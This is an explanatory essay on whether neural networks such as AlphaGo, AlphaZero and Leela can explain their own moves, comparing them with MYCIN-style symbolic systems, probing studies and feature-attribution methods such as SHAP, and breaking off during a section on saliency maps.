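# Can neural networks explain their own decisions, and do hybrids with explicit logic explain them better?

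## The 2016 claim and what it means to explain a decision

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data, not on rules written by people. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and sends the sum, after a simple adjustment, to the units in the next layer. During training, an algorithm changes the weights a little at a time, over many examples, until the outputs are right. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and a large network has millions or billions of them. Neural networks recognise faces, translate text and play board games, in many cases better than people do. Researchers have argued for decades over whether these networks can explain their decisions.

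The argument reached the newspapers in 2016 through AlphaGo, a program that the London company DeepMind built to play Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones. In March of that year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Critics replied that such a system can find a brilliant move and still be unable to reason about why it chose it. Some of them favoured adding methods from an older branch of artificial intelligence, which builds symbolic systems that work on human-readable symbols by stated rules, logic or search. A system that joins learned networks to a symbolic part is called a hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system. In the version these critics wanted, the networks handle perception and explicit logic makes the decisions. The hope is that people can then follow the steps behind each decision.

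### What people said in 2016

The claim is usually attributed to Grady Booch, a software architect at IBM Research and co-author of the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for drawing software designs. The attribution can't be traced to any text. In his documented statements from those years, Booch comes close to the claim but doesn't make it.

Booch (2016), in *It Is Cold. And Lonely*, a column for the magazine *IEEE Software*, predicted that the next generation of software would be "taught instead of programmed", which would make it a practical challenge to develop, deliver and evolve. The programme of SATURN (2016), a conference for software architects, lists his 3 May keynote as "Architecting the Unknown", but the title is only suggestive. Booch does discuss Go in his TED talk, *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, where he described teaching a system the game by having it play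 thousands of games and learn to tell a good game from a bad one. He said he would trust such a system at least as much as a well-trained person, and he based that trust on its training rather than on any explanation of its decisions.

Booch came closest to the claim in a webinar. Stevens Institute of Technology's *IBM Watson's Chief Scientist Shares Glimpse of the Future of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as calling it "a pretty gnarly problem" to understand, debug and modify a system that learns. That remark is about the difficulty engineers face, not about whether the system can explain itself. His proposal of hybrids as a remedy is much better documented. In *Building the Enchanted Land*, a November 2018 talk to software developers, he described hybrids that use learned components to process signals and symbolic systems to make decisions. It is therefore safest to treat the sentence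 about AlphaGo as a view that Booch may well have held and that other people certainly published.

DeepMind announced on 27 January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. By the end of that month John Naughton, the technology columnist of the *Observer*, had written that neither the program nor its creators could explain its moves, and that its skill looked uncomfortably like intuition. After the match with Lee Sedol, an essay in Quanta Magazine made a similar comparison more admiringly, saying that AlphaGo's developers had found a way of "bottling something very like that intuitive sense" on which strong players rely. When DeepMind produced a version that learned the game in three days by playing against itself, Responsible Intelligent Systems objected in *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017) that all the knowledge it had gained was implicit.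 The machine could not communicate that knowledge, and people could extract it only by playing against the machine.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A self-explanation is an account of a decision that comes from the system that made the decision. In Go, accounts usually come from someone else. When AlphaGo plays an unexpected stone, a professional commentator might tell the audience that it supports a weak group on the left while threatening the corner. This account may be convincing, and even true of the board, but the commentator has looked only at the board, and the program may have arrived at the move in a completely different way.

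The commentator's account is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. It is faithful only if it states what in fact produced the decision, and the audience's reaction is not evidence of that. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg emphasized this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on how to evaluate explanations of language-processing networks. They warned against asking people to judge whether an explanation is good and then reporting the result as a measure of faithfulness. People reading an explanation can tell whether it makes sense to them, but not whether the network worked that way.

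An account can also fail by being accurate but unusable. In an essay in Technology and Society, a hypothetical jury wants to know why a robot acted as it did. A lawyer could give the jury the weights of every unit in the robot's network, but this accurate account wouldn't help, so the people responsible for the robot would instead come up with a rationale that might explain the action. The jury must then choose between a true account it can't use and a usable one that nobody has checked. Most of the techniques that researchers have proposed since 2016 try to solve this problem, and it helps to ask whether each one makes the true account usable or checks the usable one.

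### Three claims in one

The statement "AlphaGo cannot explain its moves" contains at least three different claims, and evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

The claim that *the network cannot state its reasons* is true of AlphaGo itself, but not very interesting. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes one network that narrows down the moves worth considering and another that predicts how likely a position is to lead to a win. Like a pocket calculator, neither has an output for reasons. The more interesting claim is that nobody could build or train any neural network to give a faithful account of its own decisions.

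Refuting that takes more than fluent text. A Go network might explain a move with the sentence "I stayed out of the corner because my group there is weak". An experimenter can add a stone that makes the group strong, change as little else as possible, and see whether the network becomes more willing to play in the corner. The experimenter can also change something the sentence did not mention and check that the choice stays the same. If the stated reasons pass many such tests, they reflect something real about how the network chooses. Anyone claiming that the network has access to its own reasons must also show that it identifies them better than a second system that has seen only the boards and the moves. If the second system does equally well, the first may simply be inferring its reasons as a spectator would.

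The claim that nobody can recover the reasons is about people and their tools, so it can be false even if the network can't produce any explanation itself. A dog can't say why it is scratching at the door, but its owner usually knows. An investigator could test the claim by finding a pattern of activity in the network that seems to represent the weakness of a group, turning that pattern down while leaving the board unchanged, and predicting how the choice of move will shift. One clean success would refute the claim that nothing can be recovered. It wouldn't show that anyone can recover everything that went into the move, and a decision that depends on thousands of small influences may have no short account that is also complete. Failures would prove little, since they may reflect only the limits of the tools available at the time.

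*The network does not choose by weighing reasons at all.* On this view there are no reasons to state or recover, because the network responds to a position by something like reflex. In his 2018 talk Booch came close to saying this. He called AlphaGo's class of design "largely reactionary", meaning that it reacts to the board as it stands and takes no account of what happened before. He added that this was a bit of a simplification, and it is, because AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible continuations of the game. Ignoring the past is also weak evidence that a Go player doesn't weigh reasons, since the best move depends only on the stones now on the board, apart from a rule against repeating positions.

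Evidence that the system contains separate considerations for and against a move, which combine to settle the choice, would count against this claim, provided that strengthening one of them shifts the choice in the expected direction. Whether such evidence could refute the claim depends on how strictly "reason" is defined. If a reason must be something that a conscious being holds in mind, no measurement on a network could refute the claim, so it is no longer empirical. That definition also begins to exclude some people. The blog post *go figure* quotes Michael Redmond, a Go professional of the highest rank, as saying that he can see a move and be sure it is right without being able to tell anyone how he knows.

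These claims differ in strength. If a network has no reasons for its decisions, nobody can recover them, and if nobody can recover them, the network cannot be providing them. The reverse does not follow. The fact that AlphaGo does not output reasons for its moves is no evidence that its networks are unreadable, and even unreadable networks could contain something like a reason. Popular versions of the argument tend to miss this and infer that the program has no reasons because it gives none.

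Even the strongest claim allows a kind of explanation. A roof tile has no reasons for falling, but a builder can truthfully say what caused it to fall. Likewise, if networks turned out to work entirely by reflex, someone could still ask which features of a position caused a given move and get a faithful answer, though it would give causes rather than the reasons they may have hoped for.

### The standard: a program that replays its rules

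When artificial-intelligence researchers say that a neural network fails to explain itself, they tend to be comparing it with an expert system, a symbolic program that applies rules taken from human specialists. The classic example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and the antibiotics to treat them. Shortliffe thought that doctors would not accept advice from a program that couldn't explain it, so he gave MYCIN a way to answer two questions, WHY and HOW.

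MYCIN held several hundred rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this", each with a number, the certainty factor, for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Here are two rules in MYCIN's style, simplified for the purpose:

- Rule 1: IF the organism grew in the bottle without air, AND it did not grow in the bottle with air, THEN it is an anaerobe (0.8).
- Rule 2: IF the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard violet stain), AND it is rod-shaped, AND it is an anaerobe, THEN it is *Bacteroides* (0.6).

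The program works backwards from its goal, which is to identify the organism. Rule 2 could do that. The laboratory has already reported the stain and the shape, so the only condition left to check is whether the organism is an anaerobe. No one has entered that, but Rule 1 could establish it. The laboratory has also reported growth in the bottle without air, so the program prompts the doctor for the one missing fact, whether the organism grew in the bottle with air.

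If the doctor doesn't see why this is relevant, they can type WHY. MYCIN then displays Rule 1, which concludes that the organism is an anaerobe if two conditions hold. The first is already established, and the program is checking the second. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves one step up the chain and displays Rule 2, which uses that conclusion, along with the stain and the shape, as evidence that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

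Suppose the doctor answers that there was no growth. Rule 1 gives "anaerobe" a certainty of 0.8. MYCIN treats conditions joined by AND as only as certain as the least certain of them, so the conditions of Rule 2 get min(1, 1, 0.8) = 0.8, and the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. WHY follows the reasoning up to the goal, but the doctor can now also follow it down to the evidence by asking HOW the program concluded that the organism is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN displays Rule 2 and the conditions that it found to be true. If asked HOW it concluded that the organism is an anaerobe, it displays Rule 1, whose conditions came directly from the doctor and the laboratory.

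These answers are faithful because the part of the program that explains a decision reads the same rules that the deciding part used, plus a record of which rules it applied. If someone deleted Rule 1, and no other rule led to the same conclusion, the program would no longer reach that conclusion or give that explanation.

A doctor could follow the steps of MYCIN's computation, because the program worked with statements the doctor understood, such as "it is an anaerobe". A network's computation lacks this property, even though anyone with a copy of the network can print every weight and multiplication that led to a decision. Such a printout replays the computation at least as faithfully as MYCIN's trace did. MYCIN's steps were readable because people had written all of its rules by hand, which took a lot of work. Booch, who mentioned MYCIN in his 2018 talk as an example of interesting work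 from that period, also gave the standard account of why the approach collapsed, which is that it didn't scale and that beyond a few hundred rules it became impossible to build anything meaningful. A hybrid is attractive because it might learn the parts that people can't write down and keep the readable steps for the decision.

### Clancey's objection

William Clancey, who was also at Stanford and worked closely with MYCIN, described a serious gap in its explanations. He built a tutoring program called GUIDON that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The rules produced sound advice. In a 1979 test by Victor Yu and colleagues, outside specialists judged the treatments that MYCIN and five members of the Stanford faculty had recommended for the same cases of meningitis, without knowing who had recommended which. The specialists rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable,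 compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the individual faculty members. But the rules were poor teaching material, and Clancey worked out why in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983).

His best-known example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. If the program withholds the drug and a student asks why, the trace shows that the patient is under eight and that the rule forbids tetracycline at that age. This is an accurate account of what the program did, but it is nearly useless to a student who wants to know why tetracycline is bad for children. The drug binds to growing bone and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. The doctor who supplied the rule knew this, or had once known it, but wrote down only the age condition and the conclusion, so MYCIN did not contain the reason.

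Without knowing about the teeth, someone who has the rule can't see that the age limit is a rough stand-in for "still growing permanent teeth". They also can't see when to break the rule, for instance when the infection is deadly and no other drug will work.

Clancey found that the rules hid other knowledge as well. One rule drew a conclusion about the likely cause of meningitis if, among other conditions, the patient was over 17 and was an alcoholic. Because the age condition came earlier and MYCIN checked conditions in order, it never asked whether a small child drank. This order relied on common knowledge about children and alcohol, but the program contained that knowledge only as the order of the two conditions. A WHY question could bring up the rule but not the reason for the order. The experts' strategy, including what to consider first and what to rule out before going further, was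 largely hidden in the same way.

A symbolic program can store the justifications that MYCIN's rules left out. William Swartout showed this in the same year, at least on a modest scale. His system XPLAIN used an explicit description of medical facts and principles to generate a program that gave advice on the heart drug digitalis. XPLAIN also recorded how it had derived each part of the program, so it could later explain why the program gave the advice it did. This supports Clancey's diagnosis that a trace of MYCIN's reasoning lacked justifications because nobody had put them into the system.

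In the complaint about AlphaGo, "why did it play there?" could mean either what process produced the move or why the move was good. MYCIN fully answered questions about its process but could not justify its rules. It would have displayed the tetracycline rule in the same words even if the doctor who wrote it had been mistaken.

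## How AlphaGo chose a move, and what could be said about why

DeepMind published enough detail about AlphaGo for an outsider to follow how it chose a move. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol five months later was stronger but worked in much the same way.

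### From the board to a move

AlphaGo's policy network received the 19 × 19 Go board as a stack of 48 grids, each recording one fact about every point. Three grids marked whether a point held one of the player's own stones, one of the opponent's or none. Eight counted the liberties of a chain of stones, which are the empty points next to it. A chain that loses its last liberty is removed from the board. Other grids recorded how long ago each stone was played and how many stones a move would capture. Two covered ladders, zigzag chases in which one player keeps threatening to capture a fleeing chain. The developers wrote ordinary code to play out the chase and record whether it succeeded, so the network's input included a little hand-coded knowledge of Go.

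The policy network turns these grids into a probability for every legal move. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the move the person had played. On positions not used in training, its top choice matched the person's move 57 per cent of the time. Its probabilities therefore predict what a strong human player would do, which may not be the move most likely to win.

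The developers then made a copy of this network and had it play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting it towards moves that led to wins. The copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original, but AlphaGo as a whole played better with the original. The developers guessed that this was because people choose from a wider range of promising moves, which gives the search more options to explore. They still used the copy to produce training data for the value network, which takes a position and predicts who will win, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The copy played 30 million games against itself, and the developers took one position and the final result from each. Training on many positions from each game had worked badly because the network memorised the results of particular games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on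 and 0.37 on new ones. With one position per game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

AlphaGo also judged positions more crudely, by playing the game out very quickly to the end and seeing who won. A simple model chose the moves in these rollouts. It matched the human move only 24.2 per cent of the time, but it took two millionths of a second per move, compared with three thousandths of a second for the policy network.

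A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combined all of this. The program keeps a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move, then each reply, and so on. It adds to the tree by making thousands of passes, each with the same steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising move at each point until reaching the edge of the tree.
2. If the program has reached this position often enough, add it to the tree and store the policy network's probabilities for the moves available there.
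3. Score the position with the value network and with one rollout, and average the two scores.
4. Go back along the path and update the average score and the number of visits for every move on it.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most often rather than the one with the best average, because an average over a few visits can be a fluke.

### One step of the search, with numbers

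The program decides which move is "most promising" in step 1 with a formula. It chooses the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average score of all the passes through the move, and N is the number of those passes. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move. The total counts visits to all the moves from that position, and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores, which Silver and colleagues set to 5. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves people would be likely to play and that the search hasn't yet tried much.

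As an example with invented numbers, suppose the search has made 1,600 visits from the current position, all to three moves, because the remaining probability is spread too thinly over the other moves for any of them to be visited.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 900 | 0.50 | 0.089 | 0.589 |
| B | 0.02 | 100 | 0.56 | 0.040 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.30 | 600 | 0.49 | 0.100 | 0.590 |

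The square root of 1,600 is 40, so the bonus for A is 5 × 0.40 × 40 / 901, or 0.089. The next pass goes to B. The policy network gave B only a 2 per cent chance, but the positions that follow it have scored better than the others.

If time ran out now, AlphaGo would still choose A, which has nine times as many visits. The match version guarded against this by searching longer when the most visited move was not the highest-scoring one. If the three averages did not change, B would overtake A after about 7,000 total visits. A low P can therefore delay a good move for a long time, but not forever.

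All of this can be logged, and the log would meet the standard that MYCIN set. A person could ask why the program examined B and get the exact calculation, or ask how B came to average 0.56 and get a list of the positions the search reached, with their scores. But if they asked why one of those positions scored well, they would get only the result of a rollout and a number that the value network computed by multiplying weights. The calculation for B contains no facts about weak groups, corners or territory comparable to the medical facts that MYCIN's answers ended in.

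### Move 37

The most famous case is the 37th move of the second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to make this kind of move closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it seems to give the opponent too much territory along the side. Quartz's *It’s not a human move* reported that some viewers thought it must be a glitch. The move turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

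Google DeepMind says that the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". Google Arts & Culture says, more exactly, that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a player choosing the move. This figure is P, the policy network's forecast of human play. It isn't an estimate of how good the move was, so it doesn't mean that AlphaGo gambled on a long shot, as people sometimes think.

Move 37's P of 0.0001 gave it a bonus 4,000 times smaller than that of a move with P of 0.40 and the same number of visits. So imitation of human players can't explain why the search returned to move 37 often enough to make it the most visited move. The positions after it must have kept scoring well with the value network, the rollouts or both. The developers could check this because the program had recorded its scores, its visits and the line of play it expected. They could not tell from those records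 which features of the positions had raised the scores. Commentators soon explained the move by its influence over the centre of the board, but they based this on the board alone.

According to Google DeepMind, Lee's 78th move in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and it won him the game. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake in reply, at move 79, but that its own estimate reflected the mistake only around move 87. The low P probably kept the search from spending much time on Lee's move before he made it. This explanation is short and fits how the program works, but it describes the search rather than Go.

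### What Go programs give as reasons

Silver and colleagues published a breakdown of one AlphaGo decision, from an informal game against Fan Hui. For each possible move, it shows the value network's score for the resulting position, the average value from the search using only the value network, and the average using only rollouts. It also shows the policy network's probabilities, each move's share of the search's visits, and the line of play that the search considered most. Fan Hui didn't play the reply that AlphaGo predicted, but he said in his commentary after the game that he preferred it to his own.

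Players now get much the same information from the Go programs they train with, usually as an estimated chance of winning for each move and a likely continuation. In December 2017 DeepMind released a teaching tool that gives AlphaGo's winning chances for thousands of opening positions. These numbers are faithful in the sense that the program uses such estimates to choose its moves, but a player may not learn much from them. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) described professionals copying AlphaGo's early invasions of the corner without fully understanding why they worked. Players who copied these moves weren't yet winning consistently, maybe because they didn't know how to follow them up.

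In *The Game Is Not over Yet* (2020), computer scientist Attila Egri-Nagy and professional Go player Antti Törmänen argue that a player can learn which move is better from a winning percentage and a sequence of moves, but must still work out the reason. They also asked how far people can compress knowledge of Go. A proverb such as "play on the third or fourth line" is useful because it covers thousands of positions in a few words. If a superhuman program's skill can't be compressed this way, there may be no good general explanation of its play, however well people can inspect the program.

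Two other sorts of explanation do better. One is based on the program's objective. AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin, so, in Scientific American's example, it would choose a 90 per cent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 per cent chance of winning by 50. This explains why AlphaGo often gave away points when it was ahead, which had looked like carelessness. But the same explanation applies to every move, so it can't explain why AlphaGo chose one safe move over another.

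The other sort of explanation uses the search tree to show what is wrong with an alternative move. If a player asks why the program didn't simply capture a stone, the tree may contain a reply that captures five in return, which is a real reason that every player understands. DecodeChess, a chess program, builds its explanations this way. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), it suggests a concept as relevant only if a large search tree proves that the concept affects the course of the game. The method works well for tactics, where the advantage appears within a few moves. With a move like move 37, the advantage appears so late that the tree ends in positions where the only evidence of it is again the value network's number.

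### AlphaGo was already a hybrid

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of relying on deep learning alone, argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AlphaGo was not a pure neural network, because its developers built in the tree search by hand rather than having the networks learn it. Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo* similarly describes the program as a traditional tree search paired with two kinds of network. The computer scientist Henry Kautz, who classified hybrids by how their parts fit together, lists it among symbolic programs that use a neural network as a component.

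The symbolic part, the search, also contributed to AlphaGo's strength. Silver and colleagues tested the program with components removed, using a rating scale where a 230-point lead means winning about 79 per cent of games. The full program on one machine scored 2,890. The policy network alone, which plays the move it ranks highest without search, scored 1,517.

AlphaGo had a symbolic component, its search, which in the literal sense made the final decision. This counts against the claim that AlphaGo couldn't explain itself because it lacked such a component. The search follows explicit rules on explicit board positions, and anyone can replay it, yet people still complained that AlphaGo was opaque. Being able to follow every step of a symbolic procedure isn't enough to understand a move if the steps are about visit counts and the interesting judgements are numbers computed outside the procedure.

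A defender of hybrids could fairly reply that AlphaGo is the wrong kind of hybrid. Booch wanted networks to handle perception, but AlphaGo has nothing to perceive because it is given the exact position of every stone. Its networks instead judge who is ahead, which is what players most want explained. A program that used networks to establish facts such as "this group is weak", and then chose moves by rules about weak groups, would produce a much more readable trace. Nobody knows whether it would also play well. AlphaGo is therefore a counterexample to the claim that adding any symbolic part brings an explanation, but it leaves open whether adding rules about meaningful facts would.

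The ladder grids are a small example of what meaningful symbols offer. Because a human-written routine fills them in, an investigator can see whether the program has marked a ladder as working, then change that entry and check whether the policy network still recommends the move. DeepMind removed these grids from AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that taught itself, and gave the network only the stones. Programs built the same way became far stronger than the 2015 AlphaGo but had a weakness with ladders. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* notes that ELF, which beat top professionals 14–0, sometimes starts a ladder that doesn't work and loses the game as a result.

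### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

The search log doesn't show how the value network reached its evaluations, so researchers have tried to find out what such networks have learned. Most of this work is on chess, where programmers had already turned many human ideas into formulas. McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess only by playing itself, so any human chess concepts in its network could not have been copied from human games.

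The researchers defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that uses hand-written formulas to score features such as king safety and piece mobility. They wrote another 116 themselves. They then ran about 100,000 positions from human games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activity of the 16,384 units at the end of each of 20 layers.

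The researchers looked for each concept by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts the concept's value from the activity in one layer. Each probe was a weighted sum of the units' activities, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. They kept the probes this simple because a powerful probe might compute the concept itself, and its success would then show nothing about AlphaZero. They also trained probes on the raw board. If a concept is just as easy to predict from the board as from a layer, the network hasn't made it more accessible.

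They scored each probe by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. After 64,000 of the million training steps, r² for Stockfish's total assessment of a position exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy rose through the layers. The researchers concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead before any tree search begins. Some concepts were hard or impossible to find, especially ones about pawns.

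At least some of the probe's errors reflected a real difference between the two programs. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for half-finished exchanges, because other code in the program follows them to the end, but AlphaZero's network does.

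This makes it hard to maintain that the workings of AlphaZero's network have nothing in common with human ideas, but it doesn't establish AlphaZero's reasons for choosing a move. McGrath and colleagues were clear that they had measured correlation, not causation. A probe for king safety can succeed because the network represents king safety, or because it represents something else that usually accompanies it. The network may also represent a concept without using it to choose a move.

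Testing this by changing the board is difficult because chess concepts are hard to change separately. Suppose a queen is under attack while it shields its own king. Moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, so the experimenter has changed at least two concepts instead of one. Changing the activity inside the network avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, and its response might then mean very little.

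### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that someone has thought of in advance. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't already have. They took positions where AlphaZero's search had chosen one line of play over others, and looked for a direction in the network's activity (a weighted combination of units) that was stronger along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. Of the directions that met this condition, their method favored those that involved few units.

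Most of the candidates were of no interest, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games and on human games, and kept only directions that carried information particular to AlphaZero's games. They also checked that each concept was teachable. They trained another network that lacked the concept on positions that illustrated it, and tested whether that network got better at choosing the moves the concept called for.

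Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, they tried again, and all four found AlphaZero's choices more often than before. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

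Four players is a very small group, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. If the result holds up, it is good evidence that people can extract usable knowledge from a network even when nobody knew beforehand what to look for. It is weaker evidence about explanation, because the method produces a list of numbers rather than a statement of the concept. The grandmasters received only moves and continuations, and formed their own understanding from these examples. Their comments showed that they appreciated AlphaZero's plans, but nobody yet knows whether the idea a grandmaster learned is the one that the direction in the network represents.

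### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Experiments that interfere with a network while it is choosing a move give stronger evidence about what produces that move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off its tree search and studied the policy network alone. A network that picks a move in one go might be matching the position to patterns it learned in training, or it might be working out what happens next.

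Leela's network suits this question because it keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. The researchers took difficult puzzles and made a second version of each, with a small change to the board that spoiled the solution. They ran the network on both versions, then ran it again on the original with the activity for one square replaced by that square's activity from the spoiled version. They measured how much less likely the network became to choose the correct move. The replacement made little difference for most squares, but a large difference for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Nothing needs to happen on that square yet, so its importance is hard to explain unless the choice of the first move depends on the second.

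They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. In positions with one clearly best line, a simple probe could predict the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy. The three results are consistent with each other and hard to reconcile with the view that the network works only by reflex, at least in positions like these.

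The researchers chose unusually complicated positions, though, where looking ahead is most likely to matter. They could not describe the algorithm Leela uses, and they followed only a single line of play, so they couldn't say whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) repeated the approach on the same network, which has 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It reports that information from up to seven moves ahead can affect the choice, that the network considers more than one line, and that this behavior varies a lot from one position to another.

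*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that preferences Leela learned in training can override its look-ahead. In some puzzles, the middle layers favour the correct move but later layers discard it. In these cases, it would be wrong to explain the final move by the look-ahead found in the middle layers. A faithful explanation of a particular move therefore needs evidence about that move, even when the general mechanism is well established.

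### A group that KataGo misjudges

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available, combines a network with tree search much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned whatever worked. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though ordinary amateurs can beat the attacker.

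The attacker's most effective strategy is to make a small group, let KataGo surround it with a closed loop of stones, and then surround the loop from the outside. A human player would notice the danger with plenty of time to escape, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late. The attack can succeed even when KataGo makes ten million visits per move. The search can't correct the mistake because it relies on the network to score the positions it reaches, and the network scores them wrongly until the capture is only a few moves away.

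One member of the team, Kellin Pelrine, learned to carry out the attack by hand. In a comment on Marcus's newsletter, the team wrote that he had won all but one of a series of games against KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero. KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to the program's training, which helped only partly. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained attacker won 65 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo with this extra training, at 4,096 visits per move. A later attacker won 56 per cent against a newer version at 65,536 visits.

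KataGo's displayed reasons in these games would be faithful, since the high winning percentage on the screen is the one that guides its choice, but they would be badly wrong about the game. Because the program is nearly always right, a commentator could easily make the mistake of explaining the high percentage by saying that KataGo had read out the fight and found the group safe, when it had never done that analysis.

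According to a Future of Life Institute essay about AlphaGo, people used to explain the moves of early chess programs in psychological terms, for instance by saying that a program didn't understand the centre. Such explanations stopped working as the programs improved. "KataGo doesn't notice when a ring is in danger" is an explanation of this kind, and it is accurate enough that Pelrine could use it to win games. He and his colleagues learned of the weakness by watching an opponent that had found it through trial and error, and they didn't need to examine KataGo's weights.

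## Reasons recovered from a network by outside tools

Most networks lack the square-by-square layout that made Leela's convenient to study. Finding out why a network refused a loan or labelled a photograph as a bird requires tools that work on many kinds of network. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it mattered. A surrogate model is a simpler, readable model that imitates the network's outputs. Circuit tracing follows the computation through the network itself. All three have recovered something real about how networks reach their outputs, which counts against the claim that nobody can recover a network's reasons. However, they can also produce convincing accounts that are wrong.

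### Feature attribution

A feature attribution method takes a network and one input, and returns a number for each feature of the input. One of the best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It approximates the Shapley value, a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team and the network's output is the winnings. The share of feature i is

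φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S. In the simplest version, v(S) is the network's output when the features in S have their real values and all the others have a fixed baseline value. The last bracket is the change in the output when feature i also takes its real value. The fraction is the chance that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all the features. So φᵢ is the average change that feature i makes to the output over all orderings.

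Suppose an insurer has two networks that predict how likely a driver is to make a claim, and the baseline is an older driver with a slow car. The numbers are invented.

| Driver | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Older, slow car | 10% | 10% |
| Young, slow car | 20% | 27% |
| Older, fast car | 16% | 23% |
| Young, fast car | 40% | 40% |

A young driver with a fast car wants to know why the prediction is 40 per cent. The two features can be added in two orders. In Network A, youth adds 10 points if it comes first (from 10 to 20) and 24 if it comes second (from 16 to 40), so its share is the average, 17. The car adds 6 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 13. The shares add up to 30, the gap between this driver's prediction and the baseline. In Network B, youth always adds 17 points and the car always adds 13, so the explanation is the same as for Network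 A.

The driver asks what would happen with a slower car. A share of 13 points suggests that the prediction would fall to 27 per cent. That is right for Network B, but Network A's prediction would fall to 20 per cent, because it adds extra risk for the combination of youth and a fast car. The Shapley value splits the effect of that combination equally between the two features, so the shares don't show that the combination had an effect of its own.

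With more features and more complicated networks, the problem can get much worse. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the whole gap, and linear, meaning that the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their shares. SHAP has both properties. They proved that any such method can fail to do better than random guessing when people use it to infer how a network behaves, including what someone could change to get a different decision. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network repeatedly to find out. The Shapley values were correct averages but didn't answer the driver's question, which the driver could investigate by entering a slower car.

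### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

For image classifiers, feature attribution usually produces a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest pixels mark those that mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a class such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps look noisy, so researchers have invented cleaner versions. Guided backpropagation passes the gradient back from the score through the layers, discarding negative values. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images.

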